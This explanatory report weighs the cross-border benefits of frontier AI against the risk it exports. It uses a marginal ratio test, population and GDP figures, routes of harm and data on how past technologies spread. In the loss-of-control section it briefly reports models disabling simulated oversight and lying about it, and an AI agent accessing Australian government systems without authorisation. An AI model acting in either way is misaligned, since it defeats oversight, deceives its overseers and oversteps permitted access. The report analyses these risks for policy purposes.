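# Cross-border AI benefits as an offset to exported AI risk

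## What it means for benefits abroad to offset risk abroad

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Firms in a few countries build these systems, but the effects reach people almost everywhere. The benefits include new medicines, higher productivity and expert advice at very low cost. The worst harm would be a catastrophe that struck every country, including those that had no part in building the technology. The governments that host AI developers have the most influence over how fast and how carefully the work proceeds. Because they answer to their own voters, these governments have little reason to ask whether the good they do abroad makes up for the danger they create there.

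A producer country is one whose firms build frontier AI, which today means chiefly the United States and China. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. American developers released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. But on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Nearly every country is a recipient country, one that does not build frontier AI but feels its effects.

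A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the country that makes the decision. Economists call it an externality, an idea that goes back to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. A factory that pollutes a river harms the towns downstream, while a vaccination campaign benefits the neighbours, who meet fewer infected people. AI has both kinds of spillover, sometimes from a single capability. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that systems able to speed up drug discovery can also reinvent dangerous chemicals.

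*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of legal liability, counts an AI harm as cross-border when its impacts, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state's territory. This definition covers both an injury to a single person and a military system that starts a war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers often deploy systems outside the country where they built them, so the damage may occur far from the regulator with power over the developer. Exported risk is the expected harm that AI development in a producer country imposes on recipient countries by any route. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do.

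The offset is the extent to which benefits abroad make up for exported risk, with both measured in the same units of welfare. At an offset of 100 percent, foreigners as a group are neither better nor worse off.

### Two opposed worries

One worry is that producer countries ignore harm to foreigners and so take too much risk. This argument was first made about companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concluded that AI companies would under-invest in preventing a major disaster, because it could hurt a large part of society that neither owns the company nor buys from it, and because some of the losses would fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) formally models a similar problem for a firm that deploys AI agents. The firm's expected loss from a security breach is p × L, the probability of a breach times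 the loss, and outsiders' expected loss is a further e × p × L. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's losses, faces the same problem as the firm but gives breach losses 1 + e times as much weight. The firm may therefore deploy more than the planner would.

By the same logic, with a country in place of the firm and foreigners in place of the outsiders, producer countries will be too bold. Ho and colleagues give another reason to expect this. Rapid AI development brings large geopolitical benefits, and a government that wants them will be slow to regulate.

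The opposite worry is that producer countries are too cautious because they ignore benefits to foreigners. Suppose a government holds back an AI system for a year because of its effect on domestic jobs. It will count the domestic patients who would have had better treatment that year, but it has no electoral reason to count patients in other countries, who may be far more numerous. Ho and colleagues worry that inconsistent national rules could slow the development and spread of AI, partly because developers may be unwilling to export to countries with incompatible rules. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask that safety requirements not unduly constrain the use of AI against poverty. They also note that a few states make most of the important safety decisions, while most countries use AI that others created.

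Both worries arise because governments give more weight to effects at home. That alone does not show whether they will move too fast or too slowly. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the planner is more cautious than the firm because the model includes outsiders only as victims of breaches. A model that included foreigners only as patients who benefit from AI would support moving faster. Determining the direction of the error requires counting harms and benefits abroad in the same calculation.

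### The test

A producer country chooses how hard to push. It can allow the next system out sooner or later, and it can require more testing first or less. Consider one small step towards more speed, together with the extra risk that comes with it. Economists say "at the margin" for the effect of such a step, as opposed to the effect of AI as a whole. Four quantities describe it, with D for domestic and F for foreign:

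- b_D is the benefit the step brings at home.
- h_D is the expected harm it brings at home.
- b_F is the benefit it brings to everyone else.
- h_F is the expected harm it brings to everyone else.

A government that looks after its own residents takes another step as long as b_D is larger than h_D. The early steps bring large gains for little danger. Later steps bring smaller gains and more danger, because the easy uses come first and because haste eats into testing. The government stops where

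b_D = h_D

A decision-maker who gave everyone equal consideration would stop where

b_D + b_F = h_D + h_F

At the point where the producer stops, the two domestic terms are equal and cancel, so one more step would change the world's welfare by b_F − h_F. If that number is negative, the world would have been better off had the producer stopped sooner, and if it is positive, had the producer gone further.

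It is easier to work with ratios, since data on AI tend to show how an effect divides between countries and seldom show its absolute size. Because b_D and h_D are equal at the stopping point, dividing b_F by the one and h_F by the other does not change which is larger. The producer country is

- too bold if b_F/b_D is less than h_F/h_D,
- too cautious if b_F/b_D is greater than h_F/h_D,
- right, from the world's point of view, if the two are equal.

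The benefit ratio, b_F/b_D, is the number of units of benefit that reach foreigners for each unit that stays at home. The harm ratio, h_F/h_D, is the same measure for harm. The offset is the benefit ratio divided by the harm ratio, so a benefit ratio of 5 and a harm ratio of 10 give an offset of 50 percent.

The result also corrects the one-sided model of the firm. A planner who counts foreigners multiplies domestic harm by one plus the harm ratio and domestic benefit by one plus the benefit ratio. When the two ratios are equal, so are the multipliers, and the planner stops at the same point as the selfish producer. In that special case, a government can ignore foreigners and still do what is best for the world.

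The derivation's most doubtful assumption is that the producer sets its own pace. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Ruin would inflict a loss of D on each player, or 2D in total, so even a player who takes full account of its own ruin counts only half the damage and deploys too early. In the terms used here, the harm ratio is 1, while the benefit ratio is close to zero because Tan assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. The race makes the problem worse because D appears in both the leader's payoff and the follower's, and so cancels when a player compares the two. A producer in that position continues past b_D = h_D. Tan finds that this could be corrected by either a private liability as large as 2D or a rule that makes the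 winner share the prize. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first and also directly raises b_F.

Other models are less bleak. Tan discusses one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two players settle into stable cooperation if the harm from a misaligned system is greater than the advantage of being first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. This self-interest works through h_D. A government that fears for its own people may stop early, perhaps very early, but it still has not counted people in other countries, so the comparison of ratios applies wherever it stops.

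A producer may also stop because it lacks chips or electricity while b_D is still larger than h_D. The domestic surplus must then be included in the sum, so a step that does net harm abroad can still be good for the world as a whole.

Treating a country as a single decision-maker also overlooks the firms that make most of the actual choices. A firm bears only part of the damage that a disaster would do, even within its own country. If the government has not corrected for this, the country takes more risk than its own interest justifies, even when effects on foreigners are ignored.

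Finally, a producer can misjudge h_D. Nobody can predict with much confidence what wide deployment of AI will do over several decades, and a developer who would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else has every reason to avoid it if it is foreseeable. This kind of recklessness comes from ignorance and calls for research and testing. The ratio test deals only with recklessness that comes from indifference to foreigners, which calls for something that brings b_F and h_F into the decision, such as liability or a treaty.

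### An example with the United States as sole producer

Suppose that the United States is the only producer country and that a catastrophe would harm every person on Earth equally. The harm ratio is then the number of people outside the United States divided by the number inside. In 2025 the world had 8.215 billion people (World Bank, *Population, Total for World*), of whom 341.8 million, or 4.2 percent, lived in the United States (World Bank, *Population, Total for United States*). The harm ratio is therefore 23. To offset the risk abroad, extra speed has to bring people abroad 23 units of benefit for every unit it brings Americans, which means the average person abroad has to gain as much as the average American.

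The standard is much easier to meet if both harm and benefit are counted in proportion to income. World output in 2025 was $118.35 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, and American output was $30.76 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*. The American share is therefore 26 percent, and the required ratio falls to 2.85, or roughly 3. Output per person is about $90,000 in the United States and about $11,100 in the rest of the world. If a step brings the average American a gain of 1 percent of income, or $900, an average gain of $111 abroad is enough to meet the standard. Under the per-person standard, with gains counted in plain dollars, the average foreigner would need to gain the full $900, about 8 percent of income.

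The required ratio depends on the welfare weights, meaning how much a dollar or a year of life counts for each recipient. The same weights have to apply to harms and benefits. If benefits followed income, someone who counted harm by number of people and benefit by dollars would compare a required ratio of 23 with a benefit ratio of 2.85 and report an offset of 12 percent. Counting both by income would give an offset of 100 percent.

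Even the measurement of income matters. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) compares economies at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. By that measure the United States has 14.6 percent of world output, and the required ratio doubles to 5.8. The same IMF figures, together with the World Bank headcount for the United States, give the requirement for other producers:

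| Who decides | Required ratio, harm counted per person | Required ratio, harm counted in proportion to income (purchasing power parity) |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 23 | 5.8 |
| China alone | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| United States and China jointly, each counting the other's people | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| A country the size of the United Kingdom | about 110 | about 44 |

A decision-maker that represents more of the world's people needs less of an offset, because more of the harm falls on people it already represents. China has 17.5 percent of the world's people, so a Chinese government that considered only its own residents would still be considering more than four times as large a share of humanity as an American government that did the same. An agreement between the two would further reduce the need for an offset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the drawbacks of such coordination: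 countries give up some sovereignty, there are fewer chances to try different rules in different places, and negotiations can drag on when countries' priorities differ.

The test shows whether the producer goes too fast or too slow, but not by how much. That depends on how quickly benefits fall off and harm builds up as the producer speeds up, which nobody has measured. As an invented example, suppose speed runs from 0 to 100. Over that range, the domestic benefit of each further step falls in a straight line from 100 to zero, and the domestic harm of each step rises in a straight line from zero to 100. The producer stops at 50. If the harm ratio is 23 and foreigners get no benefit, the best speed for the world is 4. With the same harm ratio, the best speed is 34 if the benefit ratio is half the harm ratio, 50 if the two are equal, and 66 if the benefit ratio is twice the harm ratio. Other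 curves would give other numbers, but with these, a producer whose benefit ratio is half its harm ratio goes nearly 50% faster than is best for the world.

### Why lags and gaps matter

Benefits fully offset harm when they spread between countries in the same proportions as the harm does. This condition is hard to meet for the worst kind of catastrophe, which would reach everyone at about the same time and to about the same degree. Benefits have never spread that way. Countries differ in their adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its arrival in the country, and in their intensity of use, which is how much people use the technology relative to the size of the economy. A long lag or low intensity can lower the benefit ratio without changing the harm ratio.

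If a benefit reached the average foreigner and the average American at the same time, and both used it equally and gained equally from it, the offset would be 100 percent. If it instead arrived abroad ten years later, and each year of delay reduced its present value by 3 percent, the offset would fall to 74 percent. If people abroad also used it half as much, the offset would fall to 37 percent, and the benefit ratio would be between 8 and 9, compared with the 23 that the per-person standard requires. These round numbers are illustrative, but neither a ten-year lag nor half the intensity of use is an extreme assumption for a poor country.

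Other factors can raise the benefit ratio or lower the harm ratio. If a disease is rare in the producer country and common elsewhere, a drug against it does nearly all its good abroad. Medical advice from a machine is worth more to a person with no doctor than to a person with several. Some harm also stays in the producer country. If a data centre strains the local power supply, the harm ratio for that harm is close to zero. A given product can therefore have a benefit ratio above its harm ratio. But a lag or a gap lowers the benefit ratio from wherever it started, so a country that began at an exact balance would end up with less benefit abroad than it needs to offset the harm.

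The foreign total can also hide large differences between countries. The countries that the IMF classes as low-income developing countries have 20 percent of the world's people and 4.5 percent of its output at purchasing power parity. If the money value of AI's benefits were proportional to output and harm were proportional to population, these countries would bear a fifth of the harm and receive less than a twentieth of the benefit. Richer countries, such as Germany or Japan, could still gain enough to balance the foreign total. Whether gains in one country can excuse a risk to another that never agreed to it is a question of fairness, which adding up benefits and harms cannot settle.

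### Total benefit and marginal benefit

The test for an offset concerns the next step, and no government is choosing between all of AI and none of it. AI may well do enormous good in poor countries overall, but that does not show that the offset is complete.

Suppose that over twenty years AI brings people abroad benefits worth 1,000 units and expected harm worth 100, so they are far better off with AI than without it. A producer could spend three more months on testing before each major release. This would reduce benefits abroad by 5 units, because everything would arrive a little later, and expected harm by 12. People abroad would choose the delay because it raises their net gain from 900 to 907, and they would make the same choice whatever the initial net gain was. Totals do matter for a country's risk cutoff, which is the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept in order to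 have AI at all.

Two mistakes inflate estimates of the marginal benefit. One is to credit the next system with benefits that existing systems will bring anyway. A good part of what recipient countries stand to gain in the coming years is likely to come from the gradual spread of models that developers have already released, and faster frontier development does not bring those gains forward by much. The other is to assume that finishing a system a year earlier brings its benefits a year earlier everywhere. A technology needs complements, such as electricity, internet access and trained staff. If a rural clinic will not have a reliable power supply until 2035, it cannot use an AI diagnostic tool before then, whether a laboratory finishes the tool in 2027 or 2028. The earlier date has no marginal benefit for the clinic's patients, even if the tool will eventually save many of them, but any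 extra risk of catastrophe from the faster schedule applies to them immediately.

Marginal reasoning can also favour speed. Someone who thinks frontier AI as a whole is too dangerous might still approve of a low-cost tool that reads chest X-rays and is built on a model already in wide use. The tool adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, and most of the people it would help may live outside the country whose regulators must approve it. If those regulators hold it back over a small domestic concern, the benefit ratio is high, the harm ratio is low, and the producer country is being too cautious about that tool, even if it is taking too much risk with the next frontier model.

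## How AI risk reaches countries that did not build it

A country that is slow to adopt a new technology waits years for the benefits, but the harm can arrive sooner, depending on how it spreads. Some AI failures affect only places that use AI, while others can reach a country where nobody uses it.

Governments that agree on little else in AI policy worry about the same four extreme risks, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. The four are cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. India and much of the Global South concentrate instead on who gets access to frontier models, and on what terms. Three of the four risks, along with the more ordinary failure of AI systems that a country has come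 to depend on, reach recipient countries in different ways:

| Route | Must the country use AI? | Delay once the capability exists | Where harm falls hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | Unknown, but the same everywhere | Nowhere in particular, in the worst case |
| Biological weapon | No | Time to make and release the weapon, then the speed of contagion | Countries with weak health systems |
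| Cyberattack | No, but it needs connected computers | Months | Organisations with old, unpatched systems |
| Failure of a system in use | Mostly yes | Follows local adoption | Heavy users with no fallback |

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, a system needs capabilities such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new computers, and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. Someone also has to deploy it where it can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or the authority to move money.

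The tendency can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A far more capable system with such a mismatch might also conceal it. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did.

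None of this depends on the recipient country. A developer could create all three conditions in its own data centre before releasing anything, and people who have never used a chatbot would face the same danger as the engineers who built the system. Nobody knows how soon the harm would follow the capability, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time could not pose this risk. But the length of tasks AI agents could complete was then doubling about every seven months, so a year-old judgement about their limits may no longer hold.

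Human extinction, the worst outcome, would by definition affect every country equally, but a lesser disaster might not. If an AI system seized computing infrastructure, highly digital economies would probably suffer first, and countries that import most of their food or fuel might suffer longest.

### Biological weapons

AI can make it easier for people to do harm. General-purpose models can explain procedures and help with laboratory problems that once required an experienced colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

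It is less clear how much this raises the chance of an attack. The early trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet and found little or no difference. A later trial found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work by hand.

An attacker who uses an AI model can harm people whether or not they use AI themselves, and may live anywhere the model is available. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as internalised, meaning that the harm stays mostly with those directly involved. That may be true of a chemical agent, which does its damage near the point of release, but travellers would carry a contagious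 pathogen across borders whatever the attacker had planned. A country's death toll would then depend on how quickly it detected the outbreak, isolated the sick and distributed medicines.

### Cyberattack

A country with connected computers can suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack even if it neither builds nor uses AI. Attackers already use AI to find software flaws and write malicious code, and distance adds almost nothing to their costs. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

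The delay between a new AI capability and the harm it causes is short. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed the danger to old vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit at scale. Cheap technology has left British organisations open to these attacks, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Organisations with smaller budgets, in any country, are likely to be even more exposed.

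### Cross-border incidents in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Australian government revealed that an agent had reached public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The incident was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and the public did not hear of it until September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

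Because the breach happened during training and evaluation, it made no difference whether Australians used the models. This kind of harm can cross a border before the product is on sale anywhere. The breach is also evidence about how models behave and how well a leading developer contains them. It is weak evidence about catastrophe, because entering a statistics portal does not show that any model could resist every attempt to regain control of it.

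Attacks by people who use AI are also increasing. In November the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security testers originally built such software to probe their clients' defences, but attackers now combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploit weaknesses that are not new. The tools don't give a typical attacker new capabilities, but they make attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and possible on a larger scale.

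This fits the broader forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing what they want. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* went further in December, warning that progress at the frontier changes the risk for every organisation. Still, more attacks of familiar kinds add to the ordinary, recurring part of exported harm, and do not show that anyone could bring down the power grids of several countries at once. Better detection could also explain part of the rise in reports, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises about earlier trends.

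### Failures in systems that countries depend on

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, the harm occurs in the firm's own country, and the law does not settle what the American developer owes. This kind of harm arises only where people use such a chatbot, and it grows with the number of users and the importance of the tasks they hand over.

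Dependence on an AI tool can also leave people worse off when they lose it than they were before they had it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If a foreign supplier then withdrew the service, patients would be left with clinicians who were worse at detecting tumours. Poorer countries may also get more errors from each use, because models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data and because a clinic with no doctor has nobody to catch a mistake.

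A country that uses little AI can be harmed indirectly when a foreign bank or shipping company relies on an AI system that fails. Chin gives the example of a tightly optimised global supply chain, where a small disruption can cause failures throughout the chain.

### Risk without an adoption lag

The gravest risks do not depend on local adoption, so they have no adoption lag, though they may still be years away. If a catastrophe came fifteen years after the step that made it more likely, a discount rate of 3 percent a year would lower its present value by about 36 percent. The reduction would be the same for Americans and foreigners, so the harm ratio would stay at 23. A delay changes the offset only if arrival dates differ between home and abroad, which they do not for a global catastrophe.

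The chance of catastrophe also reduces the expected value of late benefits, since people have to survive until the benefits arrive. If that chance is 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a country that receives the benefits ten years after the producer has about a 90 percent chance of surviving until then. This lowers the offset after a ten-year lag from 74 percent to 67 percent.

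Other harms grow with a country's own use of AI, so adopting it late delays them along with the benefits. A country that adopts a diagnostic tool late also faces its misdiagnoses later, and it may get a version with fewer faults. The lag lowers both the harm ratio and the benefit ratio, so the offset may hardly change. The same holds for a slower form of loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Adoption also gives attackers new targets, because they can plant malicious instructions in the material an AI system reads or corrupt the data it relies on. A late adopter therefore faces global risks throughout, and local risks as well once the benefits begin.

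### How likely a catastrophe is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes loss of control over AI as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think it implausible because they believe either that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

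In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that if developers soon build systems that far surpass people in every strategically important activity, the default result is loss of control, probably ending in extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe expert opinion as more moderate in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a study of international law. They write that most experts who warn of an existential threat claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is highly probable.

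Surveys have measured these views, but the results are hard to interpret. Druzin and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. More than a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure is the share of respondents who consider such a catastrophe possible, not an estimate of its probability. Druzin and colleagues also write that these respondents put the odds of a catastrophe that ends the human species at 10 percent or more, but the footnote for that figure also cites a second survey, so it may combine the answers of two groups. Both surveys date from 2022, so they provide little evidence about systems built since. Expertise in building AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects over a century.

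*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* calls the situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where no reliable odds exist. Without reliable odds, estimates of the exported risk can vary widely. If the chance of an event that killed everyone were 0.1 percent, the expected toll would be about 340,000 deaths in the United States and 7.9 million elsewhere. At 10 percent, both numbers would be a hundred times larger.

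The ratio between them would be 23 in either case. If a catastrophe would strike everyone equally, a government can work out how the harm would be divided without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

The probability of global catastrophe does affect its share of the total harm. If half of the expected harm to Americans from a faster pace comes from global catastrophe and half from accidents that stay within the United States, the overall harm ratio is 11.5. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely should therefore use a lower harm ratio as well as a smaller total, while someone with Barnett and Scher's view should use a ratio close to 23.

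### Unequal defences

A danger that reaches every country can still do more damage in some than in others. Societies can prepare for an engineered disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics. They can prepare for cyberattacks by separating networks and keeping backups offline. These measures cost money and need working institutions, so poorer countries have probably taken fewer of them.

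There is little direct evidence on the size of the difference, and no solid comparison by country income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that risks may take different forms in different countries, and finds few studies from anywhere of how well measures against AI-related threats work. It also reproduces a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries, an average of about seven per country, what they believed about preparedness for attacks on critical infrastructure.

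Biological attacks seem clearly more dangerous for poorer countries, since more of the sick would die where there are few hospital beds. Whether cyberattacks would also hurt poorer countries more is not clear. These countries may run older software with fewer people to maintain it, but they also have fewer essential services online, and thieves prefer rich targets. Compensation is also likely to be harder to get in poorer countries because, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out, private insurance will leave many victims uncovered where insurance markets are weak.

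Greater vulnerability abroad raises the harm ratio. With a ten-year lag in benefits and half the intensity of use, the offset is 37 percent. It would fall to 25 percent if a catastrophe harmed the average foreigner one and a half times as much as the average American. Stronger health systems and better-maintained computers in recipient countries would raise the offset again, even if AI's benefits arrived no sooner.

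### When spreading benefits also spreads risk

Making capable models available in more countries can bring benefits forward. Open-weight models provide cheap access because anyone can download and run them, but that includes attackers. The developer cannot recall a model after release. Users can remove its safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples, and they can run it where nobody is monitoring. In 2025 the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A producer that keeps a dangerous capability inside a closed system may therefore only delay its spread until an open model catches up.

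A model does much good in a country only if many people there have the other resources they need to use it, but a single well-equipped group can do great harm with it. An open release can therefore raise the risk everywhere at once, while its benefits build up slowly in the poorest places.

Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. Specialised biological tools are a particular concern. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools. Another study found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools.

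Some evidence suggests that the risk from open models can be limited. When OpenAI deliberately retrained its open gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, the models still did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In one experiment, this protected a model against later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also make the model worse at legitimate work.

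Each release may add only a little to the danger from existing models and other technologies, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Offering a model only as an online service lets the developer block abusers, but it also excludes users such as a clinic with no reliable internet connection.

### Defences that spread too

AI also helps defenders find and fix software flaws. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. According to Horne, in Martin's account, by November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a free operating system, had patched more than a thousand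 in a month. Anyone in the world can install those fixes. Horne's agency said at the time that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered.

Defences don't reach every country as quickly as attacks do, because a patch protects only the computers on which someone has installed it. Without that lag, exported risk from this source might even fall. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to those who are slow to install it, because attackers use AI to study disclosed flaws. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders have much to gain from AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. A hospital or power company needs assurance that an automated defender will not shut down the wrong machine, while an attacker can tolerate many failed attempts.

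The balance looks worse in biology. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defence will keep up, because biological weapons appear much easier to build than to defend against. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that attackers have the advantage and that AI may increase it. AI could still speed up outbreak detection and work on vaccines, but people in recipient countries would then have to wait for the vaccine.

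Some defences avoid the wait because they act at the source. When a cloud provider repairs its own servers, its customers in every country are safer that day. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order protects people who aren't its customers. A developer that finds a model unsafe in testing and withholds it protects every country at once.

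## How long past technologies took to spread and how fully they were used

Frontier AI is too new to show how its benefits will spread in the long run, but earlier technologies provide two centuries of evidence. Economists who study the spread of technologies, or diffusion, separately measure how long a technology takes to reach a country (the adoption lag) and how much the country then uses it (the intensity of use). This matters for the offset because a country can eventually adopt a technology and still use it far less than others do.

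### Two measurements from one curve

Early studies of diffusion counted adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches tracked the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. It followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Counting adopters treats a firm with one computer the same as a firm with a thousand, and it requires surveys that few countries have kept up for long. Later researchers counted the technology itself, such as the number of telephones in a country or the tonnes of steel it made by a particular process.

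Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, plot telephone calls relative to national output for countries that include the United States, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The curves look like copies of one curve, shifted sideways and up or down. Comin and Hobijn had tested this idea formally in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) and broadly confirmed it. They used the sideways shift to measure the adoption lag, and Comin and Mestieri added the vertical shift to measure the intensity of use.

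Comparing dates alone does not separate late arrival from low use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reports that Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of computer use in 1994. The 14-year difference could mean that computers came late to Vietnam, or that they came early and few people bought them.

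The shape of the curve helps to separate the two explanations. Leaving out the adjustments for national income and for broad trends in groups of countries, the curve has this form:

log(use) = a + b·t + c·log(t − v − D)

Here t is the current year, v is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. b and c are the same for every country, while a and D differ. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down. Use grows fastest just after arrival and then slows, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. Economists can estimate the date of arrival without a record of a country's first telephone, as long as their data cover some of the years when growth was slowing sharply.

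The effects of a late start fade over time. Suppose that c is 1 and that one country gets a technology when it is invented, while an otherwise identical country gets it ten years later. Fifteen years after the invention, the latecomer has a third of the leader's use. It has 80 percent after 50 years and 90 percent after 100. If the latecomer had instead started on time with a curve half as high, it would have half the leader's use throughout.

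### What two centuries of data show

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They had data on 1,841 pairs of a country and a technology, and kept the 1,189 that gave a precise and plausible lag. The average lag was 42 years. That figure is a poor guide to recent technologies, because more than half of the pairs in the data concern inventions from before 1900. The averages for some of the technologies are as follows, with intensity as a percentage of the Western level:

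| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

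In Comin and Mestieri's data, non-Western countries used the 25 technologies on average about 36 percent as intensively as 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan and Australia. Comin and Mestieri give the non-Western average as 47 percent, but about a quarter of the estimates behind that figure come from the Western countries, which average 100 percent by definition.

The intensity figure is an index of how productive a technology is in a country, after allowing for the size of the economy, not a count of machines. In the model, a country whose index is 1 percent lower produces about 4.6 percent less with the technology, other things equal. Differences in the number of telephones or the amount of electricity can therefore be much larger than differences in the index.

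Over time, non-Western countries began adopting new technologies nearly as soon as Western countries did, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. The trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply that a technology from 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other. For a technology from 1983, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from 42 years to between three and four. Over the same period, typical intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to 24 percent. The data could also reflect a single drop around 1860, although a continuous decline fits somewhat better.

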